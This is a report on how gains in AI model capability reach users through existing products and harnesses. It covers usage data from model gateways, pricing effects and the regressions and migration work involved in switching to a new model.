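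Aids that a developer built for a weaker model can also hinder a stronger one. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), an experiment on business strategy, external reasoning steps lowered the performance of models that already reason before they answer, probably because these models have to reconcile their own reasoning with the structure the developer imposes. A different aid, which separated the reasoning into phases, helped those models but made the weaker GPT-4.1-mini worse on all eight questions. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a similar pattern in harnesses that strong models wrote for weaker ones. The best of these raised a model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, but stronger models had less to gain, and the extra structure could cause errors on questions they already answered correctly. If the shop's standing instructions take the old model through the refund policy line by line,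 they may need trimming to get the best results from the new model.

The evidence closest to the shop's situation is thin. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of 15 retail customer-service tasks in four harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the harnesses and by three tasks in the fourth. Changing the harness shifted each model's score by three or four tasks. With one attempt per task, a one-task difference means very little, but the result is still a reason not to assume that performance in customer service depends only on the model.

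The general importance of harnesses is disputed. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent gain in real-world capability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models. It criticises METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, for testing models outside those harnesses. Its main example is Opus 4.5. Many programmers described the model's release in November 2025 as a step change, but a major update to Claude Code came out at about the same time. If the update was responsible, products that only replaced the model would have missed much of the improvement.

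METR has tested this objection. In its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in a very simple harness, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of resamples. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist, which is better suited to the interactive work people mostly use these harnesses for. METR's tests run without human input, so they don't measure how much Claude Code helps a programmer who checks in every few minutes. Other tests of unaided work have also produced different results from METR's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a different benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

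Larger comparisons also disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) separates the two effects in SWE-bench's public results and finds a spread of 37.6 points between harnesses and 47.9 between models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks and found that, after allowing for cost, the harness explained more of the variation than the model did. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three recent open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the harness 0.3%, while most of the rest came from the tasks themselves and from chance.

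The age of the models may explain much of the disagreement. In SWE-bench's public results, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, varied by almost 30 points across nine harnesses. The models in the newer test solved at least 84% of the tasks in every harness, so no harness could raise their scores by much. Inkling's score, the lowest of the three, still varied by 7.5 points, while GLM-5.3's varied by less than one. As models improve, ordinary harnesses will probably pass on more of each gain in ability, at least for work that models can do from a command line.

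Training models inside their developer's own harness could work against this. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company such as Anthropic may do so, so that the model and harness improve together. A new model might then make outside developers' products worse while making Anthropic's own product better. Their data cannot show whether this is already happening, but the wide gap between Claude Code and Codex for Opus 4.8 is what one would expect if it were.

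### Why general-purpose agents let more through

In a narrow feature, the developer has to think of every action in advance. The shop's tool, for example, can look up an order and request a refund. A new model might be able to rearrange a delivery with the courier, but the shop can't use that ability until somebody connects the tool to the courier.

A coding agent's only tool may be a command line, which can start any program on the computer. If the right program does not exist, the model can write it. By granting this one permission, the developer therefore allows actions that nobody listed, including some that no model could carry out at the time. Adding specialized tools sometimes helps little. In the test by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks with a command line alone and 97.7% in a harness that also had tools for reading, searching and editing files.

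Nadgir and colleagues describe a study in CORE-Bench whose code needed a software package that GPT-5.4 could not install because of conflicting versions. The model wrote a small substitute with only the part the study used, fixed some other incompatibilities and ran the whole analysis, without a product manager having to plan a feature for missing packages.

Broad access loosens the other limits too. An agent that can open files can find many of its own inputs and deliver its work in almost any file format. It may also get around a missing input type. If the harness accepts images but not video, the model can use an ordinary program to extract still frames and look at those. Broad permissions still have limits, and an agent without the password to the shop's payment system cannot issue a refund, however capable it becomes.

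Products seem to be giving models more freedom to act. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* covers traffic from more than 200,000 teams that use the web hosting company's gateway. Requests that ended in a tool call rose from 11.4% of all requests in October 2025 to 22.2% in April 2026, and their share of all tokens rose from 31.6% to 58.9%. In April, these requests averaged about five times as many tokens as other requests, up from between three and four times in October.

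This sample covers only Vercel's customers, who tend to build web products and want access to many models. It leaves out, for example, a bank that sends its requests straight to a cloud provider. A few large customers with busy agents could account for much of the rise in tokens. One task can also produce dozens of tool calls, so the share of requests is a poor measure of the share of products or users. The figures also don't distinguish harmless tool calls, such as checking the weather, from those that move money.

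*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, another service that connects customers to many models. The share of tokens in requests that ended in a tool call rose during 2025. The inputs that products supply also grew, from an average of about 1,500 tokens per request to more than 6,000, mostly because of programming. OpenRouter serves a similar part of the market to Vercel's gateway, so this is weaker confirmation than similar data from, say, Microsoft's business customers would be.

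Neither set of figures shows why tool calls increased. Developers may have connected more tools, which would mean that products now let models do more. Or newer models may have made better use of tools that were already connected, in which case the increase is itself an example of a new ability passing through unchanged products. Counting the requests that offer the model a tool, whether or not the model uses it, would help distinguish these explanations. OpenRouter began keeping this count in September 2025, too late for Aubakirova and colleagues to report it.

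### The reachable share

The friction argument concerns a capability jump's effect on the whole economy, so it depends on how much of that effect existing products can deliver collectively. Let P be the impact the jump could have if firms rebuilt their products around the new model and created all the new products it makes possible. Let R be the impact existing integrations could deliver if the model were replaced and nothing else changed. The reachable share, s = R / P, is the fraction of the jump's potential impact, between 0 and 1, that existing integrations can deliver without being rebuilt.

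The reachable share, s, depends on which products people already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a jump's potential impact lies in code review, where existing products can deliver 90% of the gain. Another 10% lies in autocomplete, where they can deliver 20%. Long autonomous projects make up 40%, but the people who need them have only a chat window, which can deliver 5%. The last 20% depends on video, which no existing product accepts. The reachable share is then 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.31. If the people with long projects already had general-purpose agents that could deliver 80% of the gain, s would almost double, to 0.61, with the same new model.

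Nobody has measured s directly. R depends on what a vast number of private integrations allow, and their owners do not publish the prompts, permissions and step limits. Gateway logs can show how many tool calls a model made, but they can't show what it would have done with a tool it did not have. P is even harder to measure because it includes products that nobody has invented yet. A factory owner estimating P for the electric motor in 1900 would have had to imagine the single-floor factory.

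Benchmarks cannot fill the gap because they count tasks, not economic value. Even when counting tasks, the share of an upgrade's gain that reaches an unchanged product can exceed 100%. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 did best in Claude Code, solving 35 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, solving all 39. With the best available harness for each model, the upgrade therefore added four tasks. An unchanged OpenCode gained no tasks, and an unchanged Claude Code gained one (25%). An unchanged CORE-Agent gained seven (175%) because it had suited the old model so poorly.

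A high s does not guarantee a fast impact. It includes abilities that nobody has thought to request, and it applies only after products have moved to the new model, which happens much sooner for some customers than for others. The value of s also varies from one jump to the next. A model that is better at finding bugs would have a higher s than one whose main advance was video, and whenever a developer gives an agent access to another system, s rises for later models that can use that system.

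## How fast usage moves to a new model

Developers began switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as soon as Anthropic released the new model on February 24, 2025. In daily OpenRouter data from *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), use of the old Sonnet fell as use of the new one rose, while use of the leading models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement as nearly one for one.

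A capability jump would reach most customers within weeks if all usage moved like this, but at the end of 2025 most OpenRouter traffic still went to models well below the best available. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens in one sample of American businesses. Customers seem to switch quickly to a new model that costs about the same as their old one, but much less readily to one that costs several times more.

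### Where the figures come from

AI companies guard their usage data, so researchers depend on firms that sit between those companies and their customers. OpenRouter is the most studied of these firms, although it handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Ramp's August 2026 report, *Cracks in the AI thesis*, offers a different kind of evidence. Ramp sells software for managing business spending and can see what its customers pay for tokens.

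| Data | Period | Who is in it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | January 2025 to August 2026, over several studies | Developers who want many models through one API | Young firms, with much programming and role-play |
| Microsoft Azure | July 2023 to June 2025 | Firms that buy models through Azure, probably larger and older | Few widely used models except OpenAI's |
| Vercel's gateway | October 2025 to July 2026 | More than 200,000 teams, many of them building web products | Customers who chose a service that makes switching easy |
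| Ramp | March to September 2026 | American businesses that use its software | More technology firms than in the economy at large |

OpenRouter and Vercel both sell services that make it easy to switch models, so a firm that expects to stay with one model has less reason to use either. Their customers probably change models sooner than most developers who choose a model by hand. But neither dataset captures changes like Microsoft's introduction of new default models in Copilot, which can reach every user of a product at once.

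### Weeks within a model family

Fradkin's data cover January 11 to April 11, 2025. Besides Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he looked at the releases of two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each case, usage jumped soon after release and levelled off within a few weeks, although slower growth could continue.

Only the Claude release visibly took usage from an older model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models of its time. It soon had more usage than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them lost usage when it was released. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the most capable, also grew without an obvious drop in another model's usage. However, the version in his data was free and Google limited each developer's usage, so its growth is weak evidence of what customers would pay for.

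The Claude pattern is what one would expect if developers replaced older models in existing products. The growth of Gemini 2.0 Flash looks more like developers building new products, or adding new tasks to old ones, because its price made them worthwhile. Both are rapid adoption, but only the Claude release is good evidence that a new ability can spread through existing integrations.

Fradkin's charts compare usage before and after each release, without a control group. If a large app had joined OpenRouter in the week of a release, the charts would show a jump that the new model did not cause. OpenRouter's total usage also grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in three months. The Claude result is the most convincing of his cases because growth or a new customer could explain the rise of the new Sonnet but not the matching fall of the old one.

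Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to the end of 2025 and found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7, except that a substantial amount of traffic stayed on 3.7. Another coding model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, gained a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week of its release in late August. It was free in a popular coding app, and usage of the other leading models changed little. The ten most used models in December had about 60% of all usage, up from about 30% in September and none in February, when they had not yet been released.

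Azure customers also switched quickly when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The share of firms using each of the two most popular older models had been roughly flat, then fell steeply right after the release. This makes it less likely that fast replacement is peculiar to start-ups on OpenRouter, but the evidence covers only one release, and OpenAI had few serious rivals on Azure at the time.

Vercel's more recent figures show that its customers divided their Sonnet traffic between versions 3.7, 4 and 4.5 in October 2025, and that most of it went to 4.5 by January. Sonnet 4.6 then took most of the family's tokens by its first full month. In the Opus family, version 4.7 had nearly a quarter of the tokens in April 2026 and was gaining at about the same rate. The older versions remained available throughout, so no retirement date forced these customers to move. Between a model's release and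 its retirement, they clearly choose for themselves when to upgrade. The labs still set those two dates, so Vercel goes too far in concluding that they no longer set the timetable for upgrades.

GLM 5.2 had the fastest uptake on the gateway. Z.ai released the open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and it accounted for 76% of all GLM tokens that month, according to Vercel (2026). The previous record holder, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't reach a similar share of its own family until its second month. But GLM 5.2's daily volume grew about fiftyfold in its first two weeks, and a model's share can rise without any existing customers switching to it. For example, if existing customers keep sending 24 requests to older versions while new customers send 76 to the new one, the new model receives 76% of the family's requests even though nobody has switched.

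Ramp's breakdown of what businesses spent on each Anthropic model in July 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that usage can move to a new model unevenly.

| Model | Share of Anthropic spending, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% |
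| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% |

Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, and it accounted for 3.5% of spending that month, compared with 40.8% for all Opus models together. If businesses spent evenly on Opus through the month, Opus 5 accounted for about a third of Opus spending in its first eight days. Sonnet 5 did worse, even though it was available from early July at the latest. Businesses spent more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6. These are shares of spending, so differences in price or in tokens used per task could make them a poor measure of usage. Even so, new versions may not all do as well as Sonnet 4.6 did.

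### Customers who stay with a model that works

In Ramp's breakdown, businesses were still spending four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on its successor, 4.7, when 4.8 was already on sale. Presumably most of those that had adopted 4.7 had since moved to 4.8, while others had something working on 4.6 and left it alone.

Aubakirova and colleagues studied user loyalty to models on OpenRouter by grouping each model's users by the month they started and counting how many came back in each later month. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started on Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model in month five. Users who started on these models in later months left much faster.

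Their explanation, which they name after Cinderella's glass slipper, is that some customers have a task no existing model can do well enough. These customers try each new model until one works, then build their code and working habits around it and lose interest in the alternatives. Customers who arrive later have several models that meet their needs, so they have less reason to stay with any of them.

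The pattern is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. People who try a model in its first month may be heavier users who would stay active on any model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's usage rose quickly in Fradkin's data, but the model never had a loyal group of users, so rapid uptake is evidently a poor guide to whether users will stay.

The 40% figure is also compatible with a fast move to newer versions, because it counts users, not usage. By October 2025, month five for the Claude group, Sonnet 4.5 was already receiving requests through Vercel's gateway. A firm could have moved nearly all its requests to 4.5, kept one old product on Claude 4 Sonnet, and still counted as retained. Users who left for a month or two and then returned also counted as retained. Several groups of DeepSeek users returned this way, perhaps because they had tried the alternatives and liked them less.

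Azure's records cover whole firms. Demirer and colleagues report that more than half of these firms used a single model in any given month, although the share using several grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. In June 2025, most firms using several models put more than 90% of their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting with other models on a small scale while keeping their real work on one.

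These figures suggest that usage moves to a new model in large steps. A firm sends the new model a little test traffic, then either moves most of its work over or doesn't. The shop with the support tool would move when somebody changes the line with the model's name. The figures aren't evidence of slow replacement, because a firm that ran everything on GPT-4 in April and everything on GPT-4o in June used one model in each of those months.

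Vercel's customers look very different. Teams with at least ten million requests a month averaged 35 models in regular use, and those with 1,000 to 10,000 requests averaged three. Some of the gap is real, because a large product may use one model to sort requests, another to summarise and a third to read screenshots. But the gap is also partly due to Vercel counting a model as in regular use after 100 requests in the month, which is at most 0.001% of the largest teams' traffic. A team could have 35 such models and still send 90% of its requests to one of them.

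The Azure figures are also dated, since they end in June 2025, before Azure offered Anthropic's models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a new version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, but it uses only OpenRouter data, so it doesn't update the evidence on how firms divide their usage.

MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls it surprising that developers stay on older models when OpenRouter lets them switch by changing a single line. It suggests that trying out a replacement may be more of a burden than it seems, that developers may have built their applications around one model, or that the older model may suit some purposes better. In a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, many OpenAI customers still used earlier models because they had adopted them early and the models "work well enough". Anthropic's customers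 were more up to date, with 75% running Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, compared with 46% of OpenAI's running GPT-5.2. The survey excluded AI coding start-ups, which would probably have switched fastest.

### How much usage is at the frontier

Demirer and colleagues measured the capability of the models used on OpenRouter by giving each token the score of the model that processed it. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. The median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. In December, the 90th percentile was about 0.6 and the best model scored above 0.7, so about nine in ten scored tokens went to models clearly below the best one available.

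A gain from 0.6 to 0.7 on the index may matter a great deal for one task and not at all for another. A translation tool that already produces good German, for example, gets little from a model that is better at mathematics. The averages for different kinds of work reflect this. Programming had the highest at 0.51, followed by science at 0.47, trivia at 0.37 and translation at 0.32. In programming, the lead on OpenRouter passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. In trivia and marketing, users had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model.

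Figures for 2026 show no general move to the best models. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) counted a model as near the frontier if its score was within 10% of the week's best. From November 2025 to May 2026, about 84% of the OpenRouter tokens he could match went to models outside that band, and the share near the frontier fell from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen. He could count only the models that OpenRouter names in its public rankings. Firms that buy frontier models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in those rankings, and they may be the ones that want the best models.

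The share is about three times as high among Ramp's customers. Frontier models made up 45% of their tokens in September 2026, down from a peak of 53% in August but still above the early July level, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Part of the difference from Tunguz's figure comes from what each counts. Ramp includes Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and OpenAI's Sol, so a request to an Opus model counts as frontier use even if Fable would have done the job much better. Ramp's figure is the better guide to how much businesses buy of the high-end models, while Tunguz's is closer to the share of usage that gets the newest improvement in capability.

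### What a better model costs

Model replacements that require similar code changes can have very different effects on a customer's bill. Demirer and colleagues found that companies with closed models rarely change a model's price after launch and often sell the next version at the same price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, have the same price per token, so a customer who moved from the first to the second got a better model and only had to worry about testing it.

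Moving up to the most expensive tier costs much more. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026). If the shop receives 10,000 questions a day, each with 3,000 tokens of input and a 300-token reply, Fable 5 would cost $300 a day for input and $150 for output. The total is $450 a day, or about $164,000 a year. In the week of August 10, six models carried 80% of the OpenRouter volume that Tunguz counted, at an average of $0.50 per million tokens. At that price the shop would pay about $17 a day, or $6,000 a year, and a customer asking where a parcel is would get much the same answer. A price cut of a fifth, like the one Anthropic made with Fable 5.2, would still leave the Fable 5 bill at $360 a day.

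A software company may do the same calculation and choose Fable, because an hour of an engineer's time costs more than many tokens. But many businesses chose other models. In the month before Ramp's August report, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, costs about half as much and accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Fortune reported later in August that Fable's share of spending had stalled at 11%. The 8.0% in Willison's table is lower, but the ten models listed there account for only 63% of Anthropic spending. Fable's share of that 63% is 12.7%, so the two figures may differ mostly because they exclude different spending.

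Ramp blames the price. The comparison with Sol supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of price, since Anthropic's customers could also use Opus 4.8 instead, and a shortage of computing capacity can also slow the uptake of a new model. More direct support comes from firms that told Ramp they had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of frontier models, because standard models were still very good and cost less. A programmer at such a firm who would have picked Fable gets a cheaper model unless he overrides the default.

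Economists have reached different estimates of how strongly usage responds to price. They usually measure this by the price elasticity, the percentage change in usage that goes with a 1% rise in price.

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models on OpenRouter | About -0.05 to -0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different hosts of the same open model on the same day | -1.11 |

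Aubakirova and colleagues get a very small estimate largely because expensive models tend to be better, and their quality offsets the effect of their price on demand. Demirer and colleagues avoid that problem by holding the model fixed, but they then measure how customers choose a host. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, takes an approach between these two. He groups each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, and estimates -0.78, or -1.10 if he assumes a smaller total market. None of these studies estimates how many Sonnet users would move to Fable if Fable cost half as much, which is the figure needed here.

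Price also doesn't fully explain which models customers use. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at about six times the average price of open ones, and that customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Lisk found that when a product's price changed, the resulting shift in demand was about fifteen times stronger towards products in the same group, open or closed, than towards the other group. Brand, trust, data rules and the difficulty of switching may all contribute. Customers' tendency to stay with what they know, whatever its causes, helps to explain why a new Sonnet so often replaces the previous one without taking much usage from rival models.

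Fast replacement and low frontier use can both occur in the same market. In a hypothetical market, 70 of every 100 tokens go to cheap models, 25 to a middle tier and 5 to the most expensive tier. A new middle-tier model launches at its predecessor's price and takes 80% of its tier within a month. A chart of that model family would show an almost complete migration, even though only 20 of every 100 tokens in the whole market have moved and 95 still go to models below the most expensive tier.

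The price barrier also shifts over time. Among Ramp's customers, the effective price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. On Vercel's gateway, it fell by 13.6% in July alone while total spending rose by 37%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Some of the decline comes from price cuts and some from customers choosing cheaper models, which they can do quickly. DeepSeek went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens to 17% in one month in spring 2026, with about 1% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

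As cheaper models improve, customers gain capabilities they would not pay for when only frontier models had them. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on the Intelligence Index and led the field until about April 2024. By January 2025, the median OpenRouter token went to a model that scored 0.30. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models match the benchmark scores of the best closed models within three to six months, though a model with the same score may not do the job as well. On this evidence, a jump in capability reaches the customers who will pay for it within weeks, and many of the others some months later, when a model in their price range can do the same thing.

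### What traffic data cannot show

These datasets don't cover people who type questions into ChatGPT or office workers whose copy of Excel got a new default model. These may well be the largest groups of users, and for many of them the model changes without their choosing it. Usage in such products could move to a new model much faster than it does on OpenRouter, or barely move if users have to select the model from a menu they don't open.

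Token counts are also a poor measure of how many users have switched. One coding agent can use as many tokens in an afternoon as a shop's support tool uses in a week, so when a few busy agents move to a new model, it can look as though most users have. The growth in tool calls has presumably made this worse. Token counts also understate the uptake of concise models and overstate that of wordy ones. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same job, its uptake will look half as large as it is.

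The main limitation of traffic data is that it shows which model answered, but not what anyone did with the answer. If the shop changes its model on the day of a release, all its requests count towards the new model's success, even if customers get the same information about their parcels as before. In the journal version, as quoted in the newsletter post *KI ist anders*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis give the example of a hospital system that considers AI for diagnosis. It would have to redesign its clinical work, obtain regulatory clearance, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. A gateway would record the hospital's requests, but not whether doctors had changed how they treat patients.

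## What breaks when the model changes

Customers often have a good reason to stay with an old model, because a better model can make a working product worse. A task that worked with the old model may fail or get worse with the new one, which engineers call a regression. Careful firms spend time looking for regressions before they replace a model, so that their users aren't the first to find them.

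### The right answer in the wrong format

Suppose the shop also uses its model to sort 1,000 emails a day. The shop prompts the model to reply with one word, such as "refund" or "delivery", and the shop's code sends the email to the team with that name. If the reply contains anything else, the email stays unsorted. The old model chooses the right team for 900 emails and always answers in one word. The new model chooses the right team for 960, but it adds an explanation to 30% of its replies. If it does this equally often for right and wrong answers, only 672 emails reach the right team.

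The share of emails sorted correctly is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of replies in the required format. It was 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90 with the old model and is 0.96 × 0.70 = 0.672 with the new one. Since 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.9375, the shop is worse off with the new model if more than 6.25% of replies break the format. If the chosen word always comes first, a line of code that drops everything after it would raise the share to 0.96. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the program neither crashes nor reports an error.

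*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same 50 easy programming problems, sending each reply straight to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. The formatting marks had made 30 of the June version's correct solutions fail, while its gain in accuracy over the March version was only nine solutions on this small test.

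Upgrading from one recent model to another can still make a program that needs an exact output format fail more often, even when a person reading the replies might not notice any decline. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 prompts with exact instructions about the form of the answer. The newer model scored 3.9 percentage points lower under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under looser scoring that allowed small differences in surface format.

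### Prompts tuned to the old model

Tursio sells a search tool that turns business questions into database queries. The company built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and had to switch models when OpenAI announced that model's retirement. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that the old prompts passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

Many of the failures came from instructions the prompts had left out. When a customer asked how something had changed "over time", the old model put the results in date order without being told to, but GPT-4.1 often left them unordered. OpenAI had warned developers in its GPT-4.1 guide that the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. This improvement in following instructions broke prompts that had relied on the old model's guesses.

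GPT-4-32k's perfect score somewhat overstates its advantage, because Tursio had adjusted its prompts until the tests passed on that model. A replacement could only match the score or fall below it. Still, small failure rates add up in a product like this, because each customer question leads to an average of 33 model calls. If each call had a 1% chance of spoiling the result, about 28% of questions would go wrong.

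Developers also rely on model behaviour they have never thought about. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose prompt does not mention visas. One model may remind travellers about visas anyway. If its successor does not, the developer may not find out until a traveller is refused entry at a border.

To measure this, Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and automatic checks measured how often the replies met each of the 20. They tested three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, results got worse in 22.9% of cases. Results fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements,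 almost twice the share for stated ones. After the first GPT-4o update, for example, replies were 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

A real developer might not care about all of these requirements, because an AI model proposed many of them and each stayed on the list if at least one of three annotators voted for it. Yang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by stating every requirement, but the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, and performance fell by up to 19%.

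### How often an update makes things worse

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) provides the best-known early figure for how often a model update makes a prompt less accurate. The study tested toxic comment detection on five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. It used four prompts on two datasets, one of 1,000 comments from the web and one of 174 discussions from GitHub. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset (58.8%), usually by more than five points.

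That figure includes updates that skip one or more models. For moves to the next release, the results show that accuracy fell in 16 of 32 combinations. Whether accuracy rose or fell also depended on the data. One update raised accuracy on web comments by an average of 11.8% and lowered it on GitHub discussions by 16.8%. All five models belonged to one generation, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of moving to a much stronger model.

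Xu and Wu's tests are a better guide to recent upgrades. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, putting every question to each model 50 times and changing only the model name in the request. They counted a question as better or worse only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
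|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | -4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | -3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

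In every row, performance fell on some questions, even where the average rose. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary product, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. When a shop asks its model where a parcel is, the answer has much less room to change.

The repeated questions also show why a quick check is unreliable. Across all their comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which answers to a question clearly got worse. A developer who asked each question once per model would have seen 175 answers change from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were among the 202. The developer would have missed more than half of the real regressions and spent time on many false alarms. There is also no simple way to predict which requests will fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression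 under Version Updates* (2026) compared several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, and found none that worked across all tasks.

The prompt can determine whether an update helps or hurts. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well models grade whether a passage answers a search query. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another prompt on the same passages. Part of the drop may reflect stricter grading, which some users would welcome, but a product that relied on the old grades would still have to adjust. Gemini Flash Lite, by contrast, improved with each new version in most of the tests.

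### The work of migration

Engineers call moving a product to a new model a migration. At Tursio, a migration starts with 110 test questions derived from hundreds of customers' workloads. Engineers run them on the new model and use the provider's guide to rewrite any prompts that cause failures. They repeat this until every question passes. Then they run the older tests, which check that the features customers already use still work. If one of those fails, they add similar questions to the original set and start again.

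GPT-4.1 passed all of Tursio's regression tests with the rewritten prompts, some of which had grown from a few lines to a page. The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the structured method cuts this to a couple of weeks. That is the company's own estimate. Some of the saving may come from experience, but most of it plausibly comes from the test set, which Tursio can reuse for the next model.

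Microsoft recommends a similar process to customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI products. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) lists the phases, which would look roughly like this for the shop.

| Phase | What the shop would do |
|---|---|
| Discover | Look up when its current model retires |
| Assess | Compare possible replacements side by side |
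| Adapt | Rewrite the prompt for the chosen model |
| Validate | Test the model on saved customer questions |
| Roll out | Give the model a small share of real questions, watch the results and then increase the share |
| Retire | Check that no part of the product still uses the old model |

Testing on live traffic can reveal problems that saved questions miss. In Microsoft's example, an invented retailer called Zava moves its shopping assistant from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 nano. The saved tests miss a speed problem that appears only when real customers use the product pages. At least for a while, Zava returns to the old model on those pages and keeps the new one for summaries that it prepares in advance.

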